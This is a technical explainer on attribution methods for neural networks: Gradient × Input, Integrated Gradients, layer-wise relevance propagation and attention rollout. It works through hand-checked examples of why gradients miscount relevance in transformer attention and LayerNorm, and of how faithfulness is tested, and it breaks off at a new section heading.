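# Adapting attribution methods to transformers and time-series data

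## What attribution methods compute and what they assume

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one output of the model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the output is the number the network computes for one class, such as "horse". For a language model, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is the number for one candidate next token. Model builders use the scores mainly to check that a model relies on sensible evidence. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning classifier that turned out to recognize horses by a copyright tag in the picture.

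Most widely used attribution methods were developed for image networks, which consist largely of linear layers and simple activation functions. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also multiply parts of the input with one another and rescale the results. Time series, such as heart traces or sensor logs, pose a different problem because a single reading means little on its own and neighbouring readings depend on each other. Methods that work well on image networks can give misleading scores in both settings.

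### Scores that add up to the output

The model is a function $f$ from an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a single number. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the logit of one class, meaning its score before conversion to probabilities. An attribution is a list of numbers $R_1, \dots, R_d$, one per input element. A positive $R_i$ marks $x_i$ as evidence for the output, and a negative $R_i$ marks it as evidence against the output.

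For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the natural score for input $x_i$ is $R_i = w_i x_i$, and the scores sum to the output except for the bias $b$. The requirement that scores sum to the output is called conservation, or completeness. It puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a score of 3 for an output of 7 is three sevenths of the total.

Attribution in the sense used here concerns the products $w_i x_i$, which can rank inputs differently from the weights $w_i$ alone. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. With \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, the predicted capital is \$115,000. The second investment has the larger weight, since an extra dollar there earns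 more, but the first has the larger product because \$105,000 of the total came from it.

### Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

A deep network has no single list of weights, but it does have a derivative with respect to each input element. Putting the derivative where the weight stood gives Gradient × Input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Gradient × Input requires one forward and one backward pass. The derivative describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, so the method can miss an input's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so Gradient × Input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though raising $x$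 from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a reference input that stands for "no information") to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and the score is $2 \times ½ = 1$, the full change in the output. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

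Integrated Gradients requires a choice of baseline. The paper that introduced the method used a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the vector that represents a token). The all-zero embedding corresponds to no real token, but the paper justified it on the ground that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example of how much the result depends on the baseline. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients with baseline $(0, 0)$ gives ½ to each factor. With baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both results are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline.

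### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's internal structure instead. The method, described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), sets the relevance of the output equal to $f(x)$ and moves backward one layer at a time. It distributes each unit's relevance over the units that fed it, and the total relevance must be the same in every layer.

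For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the standard choice is to distribute in proportion to what each input contributed on the way forward:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

This is the ε-rule. The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming too large when $z_j$ is close to zero, but it also absorbs a little relevance. The bias absorbs some too, because $b_j$ is part of $z_j$ in the denominator. Whether the bias's share counts as lost is partly a matter of convention; Bach and colleagues treated the bias as one more unit in the layer.

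An element-wise activation $a = g(z)$ has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the output's relevance to the input: $R_z = R_a$.

For image networks practitioners often prefer the γ-rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight. With $w^{+} = \max(0, w)$, and for a layer whose inputs are not negative, it reads (bias aside)

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^{+})}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^{+})}\, R_j.$$

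Setting $\gamma = 0$ recovers the basic rule. The γ-rule is meant to reduce noise. In deep networks, the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, and so can scores derived from it. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found strong noise in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models, so in *AttnLRP* they apply the γ-rule to the linear layers of vision transformers and the ε-rule elsewhere.

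Conservation alone does not determine which of these rules to use. Bach and colleagues illustrated this with a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This rule conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output, so evidence against a class can never appear.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, three hidden units with ReLU activations, and no biases:

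$$z_A = x_1 - x_2, \quad z_B = x_1 + 2x_2, \quad z_C = x_2 - x_1,$$
$$f = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_A) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_B) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_C).$$

At the input $(2, 1)$ the hidden sums are 1, 4 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is $3 + 4 + 0 = 7$.

Only A and B are active near this input, so $f = 3(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + 2x_2) = 4x_1 - x_2$, and the derivatives are 4 and −1. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by its input value, which gives scores of $2 \times 4 = 8$ and $1 \times (-1) = -1$. They sum to 7.

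LRP starts with 7 at the output and gives 3 to A, 4 to B and nothing to C. The identity rule carries these amounts through the ReLUs. Unit A received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, for a sum of 1, so its relevance of 3 divides into 6 and −3. Unit B received 2 from each input, so its 4 divides into 2 and 2. Adding up, $x_1$ gets $6 + 2 = 8$ and $x_2$ gets $-3 + 2 = -1$, exactly as before. (The γ-rule with $\gamma = 1$ would divide A's relevance into 4 and −1, which shows how it tames large scores of opposite sign.)

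Two separate facts are at work here. One is that the methods agree. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the ε-rule amounts to Gradient × Input with a single change: at each activation the slope $g'(z)$ gives way to the ratio $g(z)/z$. For ReLU the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it is not, so the change has no effect. (This takes $\epsilon$ as negligibly small.)

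The other is that the scores sum to the output. Scaling the input by a positive factor scales every hidden sum by the same factor and changes no signs, so the same units stay active between the input and the origin. Along that ray the network is a linear function with no constant term, so $f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The derivatives are also constant along the path Integrated Gradients takes from a zero baseline, so it too returns 8 and −1. Linearity along the ray is enough for completeness. Sarpong and Commey write that Gradient × Input satisfies completeness only when $f$ is linear, which is stricter than necessary, since this network is nonlinear and still satisfies it.

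With biases, the input scores no longer sum to the output, but LRP and Gradient × Input still agree. Adding a bias of 1 to unit B changes the output to 8 but leaves the derivatives unchanged, so Gradient × Input still gives 8 and −1. LRP now divides B's 5 units of relevance among contributions of 2, 2 and 1, the last of which comes from the bias. The inputs again get 8 and −1, and the bias gets the remaining 1. To test LRP code, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, recommend setting all biases to zero and checking whether the scores sum to the logit.

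Some other activation functions make the ratio $g(z)/z$ very large near $z = 0$. A sigmoid outputs ½ at $z = 0$, so the ratio is about 50 at $z = 0.01$, although the slope never exceeds ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the ε-rule fails on sigmoid networks for this reason, and the scores concentrate on a few features. GELU and SiLU, the smooth activations common in transformers, equal zero at $z = 0$ and avoid the problem.

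### Locating the layer where conservation breaks

When the scores for a large network fail to sum to its output, the total alone gives no hint of where the error arose. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, solve this by rewriting Gradient × Input as a propagation rule. Let a layer turn $x$ into $y$, and compute Gradient × Input at both ends: $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ and $R(y_j) = y_j\,\partial f/\partial y_j$. The chain rule links the two sets of derivatives, and substituting gives

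$$R(x_i) = \sum_j m_{ij}\, R(y_j), \qquad m_{ij} = \frac{x_i}{y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i},$$

with the convention that 0/0 counts as 0. Every Gradient × Input computation is therefore an LRP computation with a particular rule in each layer. The layer conserves relevance if $\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j R(y_j)$, and if every layer does so, the whole network does.

In a linear layer, the derivative is $w_{ij}$, and the formula is the ε-rule with $\epsilon = 0$. In an active ReLU, the factor in front of $R(y)$ is 1, which is the identity rule. For a product $y = ab$, however, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$, so the factor for $a$ is $b \cdot a/(ab) = 1$, and by symmetry the factor for $b$ is also 1. Each input therefore receives all of $R(y)$, which doubles the total. At $a = b = 1$, Gradient × Input gives each input a score of 1 for an output of 1, whereas Integrated Gradients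 from the origin gave each input ½.

### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention moves information between tokens. In each attention head, three learned matrices turn the vector of every token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For token $j$ the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token $i$, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the length of a key), and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. That conversion is the softmax:

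$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, v_i.$$

If two tokens have matching scores of 0 and 1.1, their weights are about 0.25 and 0.75. If their values are the plain numbers 4 and 8, the head outputs about 7. Several heads run in parallel, and a linear layer combines their outputs.

The block then adds the result to its input vector. LRP handles this addition, called the residual connection, without difficulty by dividing relevance between the two summands in proportion to their size. The MLP comes next. In its plain form, it applies a linear layer, an element-wise activation and another linear layer to each token separately, and it also has a residual connection around it.

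Normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation,

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}},$$

before applying a learned scale and shift (this $\epsilon$ is another small constant, unrelated to the one in LRP). RMSNorm, which the Llama language models use, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. GPT-2 normalizes before the attention and the MLP, BERT after them. At the top, the logit of a candidate word is the dot product of the final vector with a learned vector for that word.

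A token's score is the sum of the scores of its vector entries, $R(x_i) = x_i^{\top}\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The linear layers, additions and MLP activations also appear in the small network above. The transformer adds the softmax, the products (query with key, weight with value) and LayerNorm's division by a standard deviation that depends on the input. Ali and colleagues found that conservation fails in attention heads and LayerNorm, which contain these added operations.

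### A time series as a grid

A multivariate time series is a grid with one row per time step and one column per channel, or measured quantity. The cell $x_{t,c}$ holds the reading of channel $c$ at time $t$. A ten-second electrocardiogram with twelve leads, sampled 500 times a second, has 5,000 rows and 12 columns. An attribution gives each cell a score, so this example has 60,000 scores. Summing the scores in a row gives a score for that time step, and summing the scores in a column gives a score for that lead.

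The formulas don't change, but a single cell, such as one voltage out of 60,000, carries hardly any meaning by itself, whereas a token such as a word carries some.

### Tests of faithfulness

Conservation is a property of the arithmetic. Whether the scores reflect what the model actually uses, their faithfulness, calls for experiments on the model.

The simplest experiment removes one element and records the change. This gives the leave-one-out score,

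$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } 0),$$

which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1. In the small network without biases, removing $x_1$ lowers the output from 7 to 4 and removing $x_2$ raises it to 8, so the leave-one-out scores are 3 and −1. The 3 is far from the 8 that the other methods gave, because unit C switches on once $x_1$ is gone and makes up part of the loss. Redundancy causes a similar discrepancy. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ both leave-one-out scores are zero, although removing both inputs wipes out the output. The method is also slow, with one forward pass per element, or 60,000 for the electrocardiogram.

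A perturbation curve tests a whole ranking by removing elements from the highest score down and plotting the output after each step. A good ranking makes the curve fall fast. In the small network, removing $x_1$ first produces outputs of 7, 4, 0, and the opposite order produces 7, 8, 0. The area under the curve summarizes the result as one number. The insertion variant starts from an empty input and adds elements, so the curve should rise fast.

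Such curves can cross. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from a handwritten zero that a sigmoid network had classified, following the leave-one-out ranking changed the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and following the Integrated Gradients ranking changed it faster after that. They concluded that leave-one-out scores better describe features in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures their joint effect. They also proved that the scores of every subset of features can sum to the effect of removing that subset only if the model behaves linearly, in which case Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP with the ε-rule and leave-one-out all give the same scores. In their tests, a very shallow network for film reviews was close to linear, and the methods agreed on it.

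Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection to removal tests. A picture with deleted pixels may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop simply because the input is unusual. One answer is to delete the top-ranked features throughout the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model is then trained on such inputs, but this method requires a training run for every point on the curve, and it tests the new models instead of the one being explained.

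Another check replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the attribution scores barely change, they cannot have depended on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing this check is necessary but far from sufficient. They also report that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with one another. A method that does well on one metric may do poorly on another, so a good result on a single test is weak evidence for any method.

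### Two networks, one function

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that without it, scores may reflect the architecture as well as the function. Methods defined by the gradient of $f$ satisfy the requirement automatically, but LRP may not because it works through the internal layers.

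Sundararajan and colleagues built a pair of networks to show this, with the formulas at the head of the table below. Both output 1 at the input $(3, 1)$, and they agree everywhere else too, but LRP gave them different scores. Working through the rules by hand shows that the result turns on the treatment of the bias:

| Scores for $(x_1, x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ |
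|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| LRP, bias left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, bias kept in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Gradient × Input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Leaving the bias out forces the scores to sum to the output, but the two networks then get different scores. Keeping it in makes LRP equal to Gradient × Input, which restores the invariance, but the scores then sum to 2, with the bias accounting for the remaining −1. This fix works only where LRP and Gradient × Input coincide, as they do in ReLU networks. The objection still applies to networks with other activations or with special rules for attention. Defenders of LRP, such as Samek and colleagues, accept the dependence on network structure in exchange for a fast method that avoids noisy gradients.

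### What the formulas take for granted

In the hand calculation, the derivative at the input, multiplied by the input, added up to the output because the network was linear along the ray to the origin, but transformers are not. Doubling the token vectors that enter an attention head quadruples the query–key products, and doubling the vector that enters a LayerNorm leaves its output almost unchanged. The products of derivative and input need not add up to the output in either case.

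All these methods also assign scores to the individual elements of the input, such as the readings in a time series. Suppose a model relies on a steady 50-hertz hum in the data from a machine's vibration sensor. No single reading contains the hum, so the scores spread over thousands of time steps. A reader who looks at the peaks will see separate instants, even though the model used a frequency.

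Finally, methods that replace inputs with zero assume that zero means "nothing there". This is nearly true for images, where zero is black. But in a sensor channel rescaled to an average of zero, a zero is an ordinary reading, and in a temperature record in degrees Celsius it is a cold day. Setting scattered points to zero can also put sudden jumps into a smooth curve, and a model trained on smooth curves may react more to the jumps than to the missing readings.

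## Why gradients misreport attention and layer normalization

The sum of the Gradient × Input scores has a meaning of its own. Multiply all the inputs by a common factor $c$ and let $c$ pass through 1. By the chain rule,

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \frac{d}{dc}\, f(cx)\Big|_{c=1}.$$

The scores therefore sum to the rate at which the output grows when all the inputs grow in proportion, and conservation requires this rate to equal the output. This holds for a linear function without a bias, since making the inputs 1% larger makes the output 1% larger. A product of two inputs grows by about 2%, so its scores summed to twice the output in the earlier example. For a product of $N$ factors, the scores sum to $N$ times the output. In a quotient, the numerator and denominator grow by the same proportion, so the output does not change and the scores sum to zero.

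Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved the results for products and quotients in a more general form. They used FullGrad, a variant of Gradient × Input that also scores every bias in the network, so missing biases cannot explain the incorrect sums. Their analysis also explains why gradient attribution behaves well on image networks. Near a given input, convolution, pooling and ReLU layers are all linear apart from a constant, and so is any chain or sum of them. Batch normalization, common in image networks, also fits this description because the standard deviation it divides by is a stored constant in a trained network, whereas LayerNorm computes its divisor from each input.

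### LayerNorm cancels almost all the relevance

Suppose a LayerNorm receives the inputs 3 and 1, and the task is to explain its first output. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so (ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$) the outputs are 1 and −1. With only two inputs, the first output is 1 whenever the first input is larger and −1 whenever it is smaller. Small changes to either input have no effect, so both derivatives are zero and Gradient × Input gives both inputs a score of 0, even though the output is 1. Yet the first input matters, because replacing the 3 with a 0 would flip the output to −1.

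With more inputs, the individual scores are rarely zero, but they still sum to zero. For the inputs 3, 2 and 1, the first output is 1.225 and the scores are 0.612, −0.816 and 0.204. The score with the largest magnitude belongs to the input 2, which equals the mean.

The cause is LayerNorm's scale invariance. When the input is scaled up, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the deviations from the mean, so the output stays the same. By the scaling rule above, the scores for anything computed from the LayerNorm's output alone must sum to zero. The same cancellation can occur in forecasting models that normalize each input series by its own standard deviation.

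The constant $\epsilon$ lets a little relevance through. Write $d_i = x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]$ for the deviations. Scaling the input by $c$ turns the output into $c\,d_i/\sqrt{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}$, and differentiating at $c = 1$ gives $y_i$ times a factor that is the same for every $i$. Hence

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}\right) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

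This is Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues, who call the effect a relevance collapse. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, one millionth of the relevance survives. (Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for these values, which understates it.)

In theory, Integrated Gradients avoids the collapse. From a zero baseline, it gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the two-input example, which sum to 1 as they should. But 99.5% of the output's rise occurs in the first hundredth of the path. A program that approximates the integral with 50 evenly spaced points, starting 2% of the way along, misses almost all of this rise and gets a total of 0.003.

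### Attention counts tokens along three routes

A token vector can influence an attention head through its value, its key and its query. Scaling one of these at a time shows what each contributes to the sum of the scores. The matching score that enters the softmax is $s_{ij} = q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}$, and the weights $p_{ij}$ and the output $y_j$ are as defined earlier.

Scaling all the values by $c$ scales the output by $c$, so this route contributes exactly $R(y_j)$, as conservation requires. Scaling all the keys by $c$ multiplies the matching scores by $c$. Each weight then changes at the rate $p_{ij}(s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j)$, where $\bar{s}_j = \sum_m p_{mj} s_{mj}$ is the average matching score under the weights, and the output changes at the rate

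$$\sum_i p_{ij}\,(s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j)\, v_i = \mathrm{Cov}_j(s_{:j}, v),$$

the covariance between matching scores and values under the attention weights. Scaling the queries has the same effect on the matching scores, so it contributes the same covariance again. Altogether,

$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s_{:j}, v)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

This is Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues. They state it for centred inputs, but the general equation in their appendix contains the same covariance without that assumption. The formula leaves out biases in the query and key layers. The extra term is zero only if matching scores and values are uncorrelated, or if their covariance does not affect the output. Scores and values are normally correlated, because the same token vector determines both.

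A small example makes the excess visible. Take two tokens with values 1 and −1 and a query of 1, and let each matching score be the query times the value. The matching scores are then 1 and −1, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is $0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$. The Gradient × Input scores break down by route as follows:

| | Through the values | Through the keys | Through the query | Gradient × Input |
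|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (1) | 0.881 | 0.210 | | 1.091 |
| Second token (−1) | −0.119 | 0.210 | | 0.091 |
| Query | | | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Sum | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 1.602 |

The scores sum to 1.602, but the output is 0.762. The excess of 0.840 is twice the covariance of 0.420. In self-attention, the query comes from one of the tokens in the sequence, so that token's score would rise by a further 0.420.

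The second token's score also has the opposite sign to its share through the values. Its value of −1 pulls the output down, but its score is positive because the derivative picks up a real effect. Moving the value from −1 towards zero also raises the token's matching score, so the token draws more weight and the output falls slightly. Whether the token counts for or against the output depends on what its current value is compared with. Setting the value to zero, which also sets the matching score to zero, lowers the output to 0.731, while deleting the token raises the output to 1.

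Dividing all the scores by a constant would not correct the excess, because its size depends on how concentrated the attention weights are. With a query of 0.1, the weights are nearly equal and the scores sum to 2.99 times the output, because the output is close to a product of three factors, the query, key and value. With a query of 3, almost all the weight falls on the first token and the sum drops to 1.06 times the output.

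The covariance can also make the scores sum to less than the output. If the values are 3 and 1 and the query is −1, the head gives more weight to the smaller value and the output is 1.238, but the scores sum to only 0.398. Some heads therefore receive too much relevance and others too little within the same explanation. To fix this, Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants, which leaves only the column for the values in the table.

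### Sums and rankings in trained models

Ali and colleagues tested whether the miscounting occurs in practice by comparing the summed scores with the output for two trained models. One was a transformer that classifies sentences from film reviews. The other was a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with each image represented as a graph of small patches called superpixels. Gradient × Input did not conserve the output in either model. On the digits, the summed scores were "almost anticorrelated" with the output, meaning that higher outputs tended to come with lower sums.

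They describe this result as surprising, but the effect of scaling the token vectors suggests how a sum can turn negative. In a transformer that normalizes before each block and once more at the end, as GPT-2 does, enlarging the token vectors does not enlarge what the first block adds to them, because LayerNorm removes the scale. The blocks' additions therefore become a smaller part of the vector that reaches the final LayerNorm. If those additions were raising the logit, the logit falls and the scores sum to a negative number. Graphormer also normalizes before its blocks, so this may partly explain the result.

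The Gradient × Input scores for the digits added up so poorly that reading them as shares of the output would be badly misleading, but they still ranked the patches informatively. Ali and colleagues ran an insertion test, scored by the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Gradient × Input reached 0.942 on the digits, against 0.324 for a random order, and 0.847 on the film-review sentences, against 0.664.

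The order is much less reliable in a large language model. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in both directions, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves, which is about zero for a random ranking. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Gradient × Input scored 0.12 for film reviews and 0.18 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, while the best method in the comparison scored 2.50 and 10.93. The tests differ, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those of Ali and colleagues, but depth is a plausible reason for the gap. Errors in the division among heads can compound over 32 layers in Llama 2, compared with only two in the Graphormer.

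### Noisy gradients in deep vision transformers

Gradients in deep networks can also vary erratically between nearby inputs, which would distort the scores even if they summed correctly. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built ReLU networks that take one number and output another, with 200 units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but in a 24-layer network the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

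Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. Residual connections alone slow the decline to $(3/4)^L$, and adding batch normalization slows it to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. They proved these results for untrained networks with random weights, and expected shattering to lessen during training. They did not study transformers, so their theorems do not establish how noisy a trained transformer's gradients are.

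Achtibat and colleagues looked at explanations and saw strong noise in vision transformers but none in language models. They suggest that the discrete nature of text may partly explain the difference, but they did not test this. Since they saw no noise in language models, noise is unlikely to be the whole reason Gradient × Input does so poorly on Llama 2.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the noise to the same terms that break conservation. The paper writes each layer as an input-dependent matrix applied to the input, $F(X) = L(X)X$, plus a bias. The derivative then has two parts. One is $L(X)$, the transformation the layer applied. The other, which the paper calls operator variation, measures how $L$ changes with the input. In the two-token example, the derivative is $0.881 + 0.210$ for the first token and $0.119 - 0.210$ for the second, where the first term in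 each sum is the attention weight and the second is operator variation.

Operator variation can be large even when the transformation barely changes. Suppose the weight on an input $x$ is $0.8 + 0.001 \sin(1000x)$. The weight stays between 0.799 and 0.801, but its slope varies between −1 and 1. Near $x = 1$, the derivative of weight times input varies between about −0.2 and 1.8, so two almost identical images could get scores of opposite sign.

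*DAVE* drops operator variation and then averages the rest over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the picture. In a localization test, which checks whether the highest score falls on the object, Gradient × Input succeeded for 30% to 33% of images across four vision transformers, and DAVE for 51% to 66%. SmoothGrad, which averages raw gradients over noisy copies, gave almost the same results as Gradient × Input, so adding noise and averaging is not enough on its own.

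Dropping operator variation is not enough either. Wróbel and colleagues still found grid-like patterns after that step, which they attributed to the way vision transformers split an image into square patches. Achtibat and colleagues ran LRP on a vision transformer with attention weights and normalization factors held constant, which removes the same variation from those layers. It scored 2.53 on their faithfulness test with the ε-rule in the linear layers and 6.06 with the noise-reducing γ-rule. Much of the noise evidently remains after the attention and LayerNorm terms are removed.

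### Attention weights and rollout as substitutes

Gradients are unreliable, but reading the attention weights directly leaves out most of what determines an output. The weights are appealing because they are positive and sum to 1, and because the model already computes them.

Attention weights are the same whichever output one wants to explain. A picture of a cat and a dog produces one set of weights, which cannot show separately what supported "cat" and what supported "dog". In a test on ImageNet pictures, *LeGrad* (2024) computed explanations once for the class the model predicted and once for the correct class. Raw attention scored 45.55 both times, while the scores of the gradient-based methods generally changed.

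Attention weights also don't reflect the values they multiply. In the two-token example, the second token's weight of 0.119 doesn't show that the token pulls the output down. A token with a value of zero would contribute nothing through its value at any weight. According to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that frequent tokens in real models often receive high attention weights but have short value vectors (after the head's output layer), so they contribute less than one would expect from their weights.

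Finally, attention is only one part of each block. Achtibat and colleagues cite research that located factual knowledge in MLP neurons, which attention weights do not cover.

Attention rollout extends the idea to a whole network. It averages the weight matrices of all heads in a layer into one matrix $\bar{A}_k$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results from the first layer to the last:

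$$M_k = (I + \bar{A}_k)\, M_{k-1}, \qquad M_0 = I.$$

Attention rollout treats attention weights as the proportions in which token representations mix, as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes. It still ignores the values, the MLPs and the output to be explained. It also averages the heads, so if one head attends only to token A and another only to token B, it credits both tokens equally, even if later layers discard the second head's output.

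Test results for these methods vary widely. In the insertion test of Ali and colleagues, last-layer attention and rollout scored 0.712 and 0.713 on film-review sentences, well below Gradient × Input at 0.847. On the digits, last-layer attention did well, scoring 0.862, but rollout scored 0.358, barely above random. On Llama 2, rollout did worse than a random ranking in both tests by Achtibat and colleagues, scoring −0.64 and −3.49.

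Raw attention does better on images. Mehri and colleagues deleted the top-ranked parts of images from four datasets and scored each method by how much the deletions reduced a vision transformer's accuracy. Raw attention averaged 43.1, ahead of Gradient × Input at 37.0, rollout at 35.1 and random deletion at 26.9. These results do not show that attention is specific to an output, because most ImageNet images show one main object, and a map that only marks that object can do well when the test concerns the predicted class.

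Weighting each attention matrix by the gradient of the chosen output supplies some of the missing information. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, this raised rollout's score from 1.31 to 2.60 on the vision transformer and from −3.49 to 9.79 on Wikipedia text. But the combined method keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot show evidence against an output.

### When attention weights can be informative

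The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions predates most of these tests. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the learned attention weights of language-processing models were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. According to *In Transformer We Trust?*, such objections rest on the standard that attention is a faithful explanation only if it agrees with measures of feature importance and is exclusive, meaning that no quite different set of weights would work equally well.

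The first observation has lost some force for transformers. If gradients misreport attention, a disagreement between the two could be the gradient's fault. The second does not depend on gradients, and it drew a direct reply. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that the answer depends on what one means by explanation, and proposed four checks to run on a given model:

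- Replace the learned weights with uniform ones. If the model does just as well, attention was not doing much for the task.
- Retrain with different random seeds, to see how much the weights vary by chance.
- Freeze the weights and give them to a separate model, to see whether they carry useful information.
- Train a rival model from start to finish to make the same predictions with different weights.

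They found that alternative attention weights often exist but perform poorly when frozen and used in another model. The learned weights thus contained information about the task that the alternatives lacked. Both the criticism and the reply concern attention added to recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Transformers stack many layers of attention, so a result for one attention layer does not automatically apply to them.

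Attention weights are more reliable as evidence of where a head moves information. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reviews studies that use them this way. In BERT, some heads consistently attend to a token at a fixed distance, and others follow a particular grammatical relation. Another study found that attention in a language model matches grammatical structure best in the middle layers. The weights are the same for every output, but this doesn't matter when studying the head itself. Finding out whether a particular prediction depended on what the head moved still requires following the values through the rest of the network.

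## Holding attention weights and normalization factors constant

LRP has rules for linear layers, additions and activations, so it can in principle follow the values from layer to layer. It originally had no suitable rule for the softmax, or for products in which both factors depend on the input.

### Early attempts to use LRP on attention

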